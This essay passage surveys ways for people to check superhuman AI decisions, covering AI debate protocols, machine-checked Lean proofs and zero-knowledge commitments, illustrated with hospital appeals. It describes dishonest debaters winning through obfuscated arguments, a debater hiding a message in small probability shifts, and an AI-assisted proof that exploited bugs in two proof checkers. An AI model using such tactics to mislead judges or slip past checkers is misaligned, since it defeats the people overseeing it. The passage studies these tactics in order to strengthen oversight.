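Their own experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier as the judge instead of a human. Like the one in Guan and colleagues' test, it judged from only a few pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six at random. Two systems that could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. The honest system won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer. This suggests that a decision-maker should have to state its grounds before an appeal begins.

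### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems. The researchers chose judges who had done well on a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debaters defending wrong answers soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, debaters dodged questions, so new rules made them state explicit claims, one of which the next round would examine.

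Despite every change, a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

They give a recipe from logic for defending a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first step is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step to attack. The debater can then defend each step with two more, chosen so that a true step always rests on two true ones and a false step on one true and one false. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

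This argument is as long as the ledger, but the challenger cannot add up half of it and check the total.

Prime numbers provide another example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing its factors, which nobody knows a practical way to find. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none from X upwards. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor is. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They found no similar way to expose the dishonest argument in the physics debates.

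An expert may know something without having an argument for it that a layperson could follow. Suppose the decision-maker wants to close a maternity ward and defends the closure with 1,024 forecasts, one for each village. A challenger that has learned from hundreds of earlier closures may be confident that this one will do harm. But that confidence comes from the general pattern, so it may not help the challenger find the village whose forecast is wrong.

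The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. For one physics question, an honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A judge will accept false claims if they accept every argument that nobody can fault, but will reject true ones if they reject every argument that might hide a flaw.

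Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. With real debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify step by step, and these are far fewer than the questions in PSPACE.

### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes one remedy. The system making the decision writes out all its reasoning in steps that a person could judge, the other system points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, however long the argument is. The honest system needs only a little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

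They apply this to drafting laws, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gained enormous power by inserting a few key phrases that the legislators who voted for them didn't understand. The post suggests that someone with equal legal skill and the opposite aim should have helped draft the laws, so that the legislators would only have had to consider the phrases this person pointed out.

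People can disagree about a judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the decision-maker state what share of people would agree with it, such as three quarters of experts. If the challenger disputes the figure, the judge polls people and rules against the decision-maker when the result is far from the stated share. The size of the poll doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the numbers in the published procedure it takes about 20 million answers, even when an error of one percentage point in the judgements can move the final result by no more than one point. A tighter proof would presumably allow a much smaller poll.

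A greater difficulty is that the argument must be short enough to write out. An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps by using shortcuts learned from its training data, but the 2024 post points out that an argument in steps a person could judge might be as long as the training data itself. The decision-maker could instead outline the argument and expand only the steps the challenger disputes, but the challenger would then have to know which step to dispute, so the obfuscated argument would work again.

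### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic structure of debate but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The decision-maker, called the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The challenger, called the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down the same way. The last round ends with a human judgement.

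Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The obfuscated argument therefore gives the prover no advantage, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

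Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general, with computing power comparable to the prover's. Each extra claim in a round multiplies the effort by more than eight, so a round can have only a few claims. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected an error in the first version of the main theorem. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them true. The estimator claims that exactly one is false but that it can't tell which. It can then give every step a 99 per cent chance of being true while denying the conclusion. The prover can show that the estimator was wrong about any step it picks, but only by one percentage point. The judge can't distinguish this from an honest estimator facing an obfuscated argument.

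The procedure therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the steps can't change the conclusion much. Suppose a drug works if most of the 99 studies of it are sound and favourable, and 66 are. To deny that the drug works, the estimator has to imply that at least 17 of the 66 are flawed, which means giving them an average probability of being sound of at most about 74 per cent. The prover can then expose an error of about 26 points instead of one.

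Stability resembles the robustness that single-prover procedures need. If every honest argument for a true claim is unstable, the procedure can't distinguish the claim from a false one, so it rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as natural where people's judgements are imprecise, since an argument that fails if any judgement is slightly off deserves suspicion.

Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised the work in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Barnes commented under it. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always known that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted to know how a judge could accept the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new procedure solved her original examples. As she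 understood stability, it excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct.

Irving agreed with her. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments, though it proves that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the problem may be less common than those debates suggested, but nobody has measured how common it is.

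The guarantee against a lying prover also holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training, but an appellant needs protection in her own case.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler procedure that protects against lies on every question. The decision-maker breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the challenger objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the decision-maker loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random and the debate continues on that one.

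Suppose the decision-maker says that 66 of 99 published papers support its claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too, so the challenger can pick one of the 66 at random and expose the lie about one time in four, without knowing which papers are bad. If the decision-maker says that only 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so it can object to the argument instead.

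Li and colleagues measure this with a number that is 4 for a two-thirds majority and 100 for a chain of 100 steps that must all be true. Each layer of claims lowers the chance that a debate reaches a lie. If each paper's soundness rests on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, with a two-thirds majority at every layer, one debate catches a lie with probability of at least 1 in 64. The panel would need to hold 191 debates for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Each debate ends with one small human judgement, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

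Honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays, which Li and colleagues expect will make training harder.

They also prove that no procedure can do much better if it can only ask people questions and cannot inspect how they reach their judgements. For a chain of 100 steps, that means checking a large share of them. To do better, researchers would have to use the challenger's ability to solve problems or find some structure in human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like a program.

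For the benefit with 1,000 conditions, an approval scores 1,000 on their measure, and a refusal that names one unmet condition scores 1.

### What the systems have learned

All this work assumes that an AI system's advantage over people is mainly computational. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the advantage may lie more in having learned facts about the world that people haven't. The paper argues that physical computers are unlikely ever to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems. When a system seems to solve them, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned which cases nature tends to produce.

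In 2020 Barnes and Christiano made a related distinction between what people and machines know by reasoning step by step and what they know by generalising from data. They thought debate tests mainly the reasoning. Suppose the decision-maker delays the woman's operation because it has learned from millions of records that patients like her recover badly in winter. It may have no chain of reasons for the challenger to attack. The panel could check how accurate its past forecasts were, but that would be evidence about its forecasts in general, not about its forecast for her.

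This criticism applies more to forecasts than to plans, because the challenger can still show that a plan breaks a rule or that a better one exists.

Lechner and colleagues also study how debaters learn from a judge's verdicts. In one problem they constructed, opposing debaters who each try to avoid unnecessary losses can still give wrong answers half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. They also show that in some problems, each wrong verdict leads debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d*, the most they would make in total with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, and it isn't known how often real training resembles them. Still, a panel whose rulings helped train the systems that argue before it would have reason to worry about its own errors.

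### A correct verdict can come with other beliefs

A debater can lead a judge to the right verdict while also shaping the judge's beliefs about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a system proves it, but the system can choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

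In the version of doubly-efficient debate where a system states probabilities, the system can hide a message by shifting each probability slightly in a direction that depends on the message. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect its chance of winning, because the challenger can't distinguish them from ordinary error. Over many rounds, though, the shifts add up, and the transcript can reveal a lot about the message. The calculation behind this result measures how much a judge could learn from the transcript, so it doesn't show that real judges would notice the message or believe it.

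Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting the challenger object to a persistent drift over many rounds, even if no single figure is far enough off to challenge. If the challenger looks at four times as many rounds, the smallest drift it can catch is half as large, but the judge then has more to check. The fix works only against this form of influence.

In an appeal, the decision-maker could defend a correct refusal with examples that all happen to make the woman's surgeon look slow. The panel would rule correctly on her case but might then distrust the surgeon in the next case.

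### What an appeal could promise

Suppose the law gave the woman a challenger as able as the decision-maker, with access to the same records, and required the decision-maker to state its grounds before the debate began. If the refusal rested on a false claim and the panel judged the last step correctly, she could expect the debate to expose the falsehood, though if the argument had many layers, the debate would have to be repeated enough times. This would hold no matter how much more capable the two systems were than the panel. Her prospects would be much better than with the panel alone, which could check only the faults she thought to allege.

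She would depend heavily on the challenger. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says the two systems need to be the same or similar models, because a stronger system could make arguments that a weaker one can't answer. The obvious challenger is therefore a copy of the decision-maker. But a copy would probably make the same mistakes, and a debate can't expose an error that both sides share. If the hospital's records give the wrong length for her operation and both systems rely on them, neither will dispute it. The woman would need a way to give the panel her own evidence.

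The appeal might not uphold every sound decision. If the real reason for a refusal is a long chain in which every step matters, the panel has to reject the argument, because a false one could look the same. She would then get a bed in place of another patient, whom nobody had shown to be less entitled to it. The panel could instead uphold any refusal that the challenger couldn't fault, but obfuscated arguments would then succeed. The law would have to decide who loses out when doubt remains. Irving and colleagues would also let a system argue that nobody can settle the question in the time available, if it can justify this.

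A debate would help little with a dispute about values. The two systems could set out what would follow if a year in pain carried more than 300 penalty points, but the panel would still have to decide how many it should carry.

Irving and colleagues want systems to be free to agree, so that neither has to defend a false answer. Unlike a lawyer, her challenger should therefore say so at once if it found the refusal correct, and the appeal would end before the panel had heard any argument on her side. A legislature that wanted her to have a hearing as well as a correct answer would have to provide for the hearing separately.

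## Formal and cryptographic proofs checked by machine

A proof that no hospital plan beats the published one could run to millions of steps, too many for a panel of three people to read. A computer could check every step using a program much simpler than the system that found the proof. The panel would need to trust that program and understand the statement it had checked, but would not need to read the proof. Mathematicians already face this problem, because AI systems now prove theorems with arguments too long for anyone to read in full.

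### How Lean checks a proof

Many of these proofs are in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces Lean's appeal to the fact that no researcher can personally verify every result. In Lean, the claim that no plan within the region's original limits serves more than 11,000 patients looks like this:

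```
theorem no_better_plan (x y : ℕ)
    (budget : x + y ≤ 4)
    (specialists : x + 3*y ≤ 6)
    (sites : x ≤ 3) :
    3*x + 2*y ≤ 11 := by omega
```

The first line introduces *x* and *y*, the numbers of type A and type B clinics, as whole numbers. The next three lines give the limits, and the last gives the conclusion in thousands of patients. Everything before `:=` is the *statement*. The proof is the command `omega`, which makes Lean search for an argument using a standard method for sums of whole numbers.

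The search produces a *proof term*, which spells out the argument in tiny steps that must each follow one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks the steps and rejects any that break the rules, even if `omega` has a bug or a dishonest AI system wrote the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

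An author can still cheat by adding an *axiom*, a claim that Lean accepts without proof, or by writing `sorry`, which fills a gap in an unfinished proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the proof used `sorry`, so a reader can check for both in a few seconds.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you take any whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

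The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. He adds that nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

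In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when your own car breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in favour of independent checkers. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the system found.

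Two checkers are probably safer than one, but an adversary would look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each, as the Collatz disproof did. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof combined the two bugs, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Since then Lean's developers have produced a checker with a proof of its own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory used in the proof is itself contradictory. It doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To guard against these, Breitner had AI translate the checker into another programming language, where the same bug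 is unlikely to exist, and verified the translation. Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a single bug would now have to both invalidate that proof and let a false theorem through, which is much less likely than either alone.

The panel can use proof checkers without understanding the decision, and the checkers are the same for every case, so thousands of people have a reason to look for faults in them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. A system that governs a country might have more reason to try, so the panel should use checkers that the system had no part in writing.

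The body reviewing a decision should also run the proof checks on its own computers, which may be expensive. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog, which is written by mathematicians who use Lean, the post's author ran out of memory when trying to check the proof. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a loan is harmless between mathematicians, but an appellant could reasonably object if the decision-maker supplied the computer used to clear its decision.

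### Is it a proof if nobody can read it?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

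In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked because no person could. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and see for herself that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof, so he concluded that accepting it meant changing what "proof" means and letting a kind of experiment into mathematics.

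Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability is how people check a proof and does not affect whether it is one, so a proof need not be surveyable if there is another good way to check it. A later version of the four-colour proof, which Georges Gonthier wrote for the proof assistant Coq, seems to fit this view, because a general-purpose proof checker verified every step.

Teller's reply is enough for a panel that only wants to catch errors. But Tymoczko was right that confidence in such a proof depends partly on experience with machines, and the Collatz episode is an example of that experience going wrong. Human checking is fallible too. In 2019 Scott Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed ten years earlier, and the proof turned out to contain a fallacy.

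The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had found using one of Anthropic's internal models. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he hasn't yet understood the proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through it and understood it.

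Four of those experts wrote an explanation for others, with help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four main steps and proves a weaker numerical result to make the ideas clearer. When a proof like this one exists, people can have both a machine's check and human understanding. The 17.4 million lines may also contain an argument that people can learn, but finding it is a separate task, and the certificate is valid whether or not anyone does it.

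Most appellants would be in Aaronson's position or a worse one. They could rely on the certificate immediately, and on experts if any had managed to follow the argument. If the law entitles them to reasons as well as a correct result, as the Court of Justice held in CK's case, the certificate alone won't be enough.

### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unpublished AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers had none, according to the Xena Project post. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong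 sign.

But Lean code didn't always mean that a computer had checked the paper's main claim. According to the post, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

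A statement can also look right and be wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Xena Project post gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct to most people. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

This mistake would be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because they make it easier to prove. Suppose the hospital's rule is that no surgeon's remaining time may fall below zero, and someone writes it in Lean with natural numbers. The surgeon has 300 minutes, the two operations on the list take 210, and the woman's would take 120. The rule then requires 300 − 210 − 120 ≥ 0. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean sets the result of the subtraction to 0 and accepts the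 plan. Every plan would pass, however overworked the surgeons. If the rule instead requires 210 + 120 ≤ 300, Lean rejects the plan.

Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. If someone mistyped the clinics' site limit as *x* ≥ 5, no plan could satisfy it together with the budget limit *x* + *y* ≤ 4. Lean could then prove any claim about "every plan within the limits", including that none of them serves any patients. The panel can guard against this by asking for at least one plan that meets all the assumptions. It can also test the specification on plans with known faults to see whether they fail.

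For an ordinary theorem, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the original statement with its Lean version quickly. Some statements are too long for this. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state, because Lean's main library lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project post says its writer has yet to meet anybody who claims to have checked them carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them.

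A machine-checked proof of a theorem that lists every group of some kind is good evidence that its definitions are right, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A proof wouldn't give the same assurance about a hospital's rules. If someone wrote the rule about sharing rooms incorrectly, the decision-maker would produce a plan that obeyed the wrong rule, with a valid proof.

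The Xena Project's post led a small website, Artificial Wasteland, to examine its own claims. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site checked whether each of its 26 Lean files proved what the site claimed, ran, used only the listed axioms, and was accepted by a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen of the site's English statements claimed more than the files proved.

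A panel that reads a decision together with its reasons has a further problem, because a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written argument for it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point this out in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the proof had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

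Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't settle whether the paper is correct. They also prove that translating every possible mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it in general. A particular hospital's rules may still be easy to translate.

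If the hospital's decision-maker sent the woman a page of reasons and a machine-checked proof, the panel could be sure of the conclusion even if the reasons were nonsense. Each reason she might rely on would need its own formal statement and proof.

### Sealing a decision without revealing it

Proof assistants suit claims that the decision-maker can make in public. But government files contain tax returns, medical records and rules that officials keep secret to prevent evasion. With cryptography, officials can prove claims about such material without publishing it.

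The first tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The decision-maker runs a mathematical procedure on a document and publishes the result, a short string of characters. The decision-maker can later reveal the document with an *opening key*, and anyone can check that the two match the string. A good commitment is *binding*, meaning that no other document and key will match, and *hiding*, meaning that the string doesn't reveal the contents.

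A plain hash, the short fingerprint the panel used earlier to fix a list of answers, may not hide the data it was made from. If a department published the hash of an applicant's date of birth, someone could hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matched. Commitments prevent this by mixing in a long random number, which becomes part of the opening key.

The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The test with the colour-blind official was one. Correct answers convinced him that the folders had different colours, but he learned nothing else, because he already knew the right answers from his own coin tosses.

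The same idea works with private records. Suppose the hospital has three isolation wards and 20 pairs of patients who must not share a ward because one might infect the other. The decision-maker claims to have an arrangement that keeps all 20 pairs apart, but won't reveal where anyone is.

1. It shuffles the names of the three wards at random, so that ward A might become "C", and publishes a separate commitment to each patient's relabelled ward.
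2. The panel picks one of the 20 pairs at random.
3. The decision-maker opens those two patients' commitments, and the panel checks that the labels are different.
4. They repeat this with a fresh shuffle each time.

If the decision-maker has no such arrangement, at least one pair must have matching labels in every round, so the panel has at least a 1/20 chance of catching the lie each time. The chance that the lie is still undetected is less than 5 per cent after 59 rounds and less than one in 25,000 after 200. In each round the panel learns only that two labels differ, and because the labels change every round, it can't piece the arrangement together.

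Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this procedure in 1986 for colouring maps and networks. Sharing out three wards is the same problem as colouring with three colours, which is NP-complete, so any claim with a short certificate can be translated into it. Modern proofs are much shorter. They can also replace the live panel by deriving the random choices from a hash of the commitments, so that anybody can check the published proof. The decision-maker could then privately try many sets of commitments until one happened to pass, so the chance of cheating successfully has to be small enough that even trillions of attempts would fail.

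### A lottery that people can check

Each year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent residence visas, open to people from countries that send few immigrants. It sorts applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order, and takes as many from the top as a formula in the law allows. Winners still have to pass screening.

The law governing the US visa lottery is public, but applicants have reason to distrust the results. Kroll and colleagues report that programming errors and lax management spoiled the 2012 lottery. Some people suspect the US government of picking favourites, which can endanger the winners, because others may take a visa as evidence that they secretly helped American agencies. Publishing the program would not help much, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would give different winners.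 The State Department also can't publish the list of applicants, because many of them don't want anyone to know that they applied.

Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that would work roughly as follows.

1. Long before the lottery, the department publishes a commitment to its software and another to a random number it has chosen.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to the data in them.
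3. Officials draw a second random number at a public ceremony, as state lotteries do. The department combines the two numbers, and possibly numbers that applicants supply, into a *seed*, from which the software calculates all its random choices.
4. The department runs the lottery and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications and the seed, gives the announced results.

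The seed replaces the operating system's random numbers and makes the lottery repeatable. Combining numbers from different sources to make the seed protects the lottery from manipulation. Suppose the department has sealed the number 7,310 and the ceremony produces 5,204. They add up to 12,514, and dropping the first digit leaves 2,514 as the seed. A fair draw makes all 10,000 possible seeds equally likely, whatever number the department sealed. Anyone who rigs the draw still doesn't know the sealed number, so the department and the people who run the ceremony would have to cheat together to choose a winner. A real seed would need far more than four digits, so that nobody could work out every possible result in advance.

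The department could also try different orders of the applications until it got the result it wanted, so it has to fix the order before the draw. Kroll and colleagues suggest assuming the worst if the department refuses to open a commitment, as courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

An applicant who lost could check that the department had fixed its software before it knew who would apply, and that the same software had processed everybody. If she had the key to her entry, she could also check that her own data were in the sealed set. She wouldn't need to see any other applicant's details. A winner could show suspicious neighbours that he had been chosen at random. A court that doubted the proof could order the department to open the commitments and run the lottery again.

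Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the department could add fake entries and, if one won, give the place to anyone it liked. Proving that every entry belongs to a real applicant is harder, although research on secure electronic voting offers methods. The proof also doesn't show that the software follows the law. An auditor would have to read the code to check that, but one audit would cover every applicant because the proof ties each result to the same code.

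A draw like this would also let the hospital prove that it chose fairly among equally good plans, if someone else could confirm that the list of plans was complete.

### One rule for everyone, even a bad one

The redesigned lottery guarantees *procedural regularity*, which means that officials fixed one rule in advance and applied it in the same way to everyone. Kroll and colleagues note that this "does not, however, guarantee that such practices are themselves good policy". The proof would be just as valid if the law gave visas only to people whose surnames began with A. The Houston court made the same point when it separated a correctly calculated score from a valid measure of teaching.

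If the decision-maker is superhuman, people may be unable to read the rule it follows. The hospital could still commit to its whole AI system and prove that the same system had handled every patient. This would rule out an official secretly changing one person's result, but not a system that had learned to put its critics last, since that is also a single rule, fixed in advance and applied to everyone.

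Proofs can detect some such rules. Kroll and colleagues describe proofs that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender had been reversed. The software makes the decision twice, once with the altered record, and proves that the results match. The hospital could do the same with the woman's public statements removed. But the test detects only the effect of information that someone thinks to alter. A system that had no record of her statements might still disadvantage people who read the same newspaper or live in the same district. Kroll and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide which kinds of unequal treatment the software has to avoid.

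The law often requires people to reveal a secret in order to prove something about it. Kenneth Bamberger, Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues call this a verification dilemma in their 2022 article *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, and argue that zero-knowledge proofs can sometimes let people prove the fact without revealing the secret. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a sales contractor who has to show that she paid enough tax before a client will pay her. With such a proof, she could show this without disclosing her prices.

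A superhuman system might break the cryptography that all of this relies on. No commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. If the published string reveals nothing about the document, it must also be compatible with other documents, and someone with unlimited computing power could find a key that opens it to one of them. A government therefore has to choose which property would survive such an attacker. Binding matters more for an appeal, because it stops the decision-maker from changing the record. But the secrecy of people's medical data would then depend on hiding that such an attacker could break, and anyone can keep a copy of a public commitment until a stronger computer can open it.

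### Decisions that arrive with proofs

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*, which combines formal proofs with commitments. A named authority publishes a rule that a computer can test, so that any pair of input and output either complies or doesn't. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer complies, and independent programs check the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, whoever is using it seals the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the version of the checking program in a commitment. The commitment goes into a public record that allows additions but no changes, and the proof stays sealed unless there is an audit.

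Requiring a decision-maker to seal its grounds before it acts would help appeals, because the decision-maker couldn't replace them with better ones after learning what the appellant objected to. The sealed proof might still have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but the panel would at least be testing the proof that accompanied the decision when it took effect.

Avni and colleagues have built working versions for calculating tax, checking whether self-driving cars follow rules, and making recommendations more transparent. For tax, suppose the rule is 20 per cent of income above £12,000, and an employer has signed a statement that a worker earned £30,000. The system returns a bill of £3,600 and a proof that the rule requires this amount. If the worker appeals on the ground that the system miscalculated, the panel can dismiss the appeal in seconds.

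The proposal covers only rules that a computer can decide in a limited number of steps. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, and they treat the correctness of the rule and the authenticity of the inputs as separate problems. A signature identifies who supplied a figure but doesn't make it true. If the employer had typed £33,000 by mistake, the system would have returned a bill of £4,200 with an equally valid proof. The worker's best evidence would be her payslips, and the panel would have to read them itself.

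## How well people check work they could not have done

Even with good proof-checking software, somebody still has to read the worker's payslips, judge the last step of a debate, or notice that a formal rule differs from the law. The argument for appeals assumes that superhuman decisions can come with certificates that people can check, so it partly depends on how well people check things. One discouraging early sign is a 2022 survey of policies that require people to oversee algorithms, cited by Laux (2023) in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. The survey concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, because they trust algorithms either too much or too little.

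Zhang and colleagues left open how reliably people carry out checks. Other researchers have measured how often people reach the right answer when AI systems argue in front of them, advise them or explain themselves. Most of these experiments offer one right answer and one wrong one, so people who guessed would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

### Judging a debate

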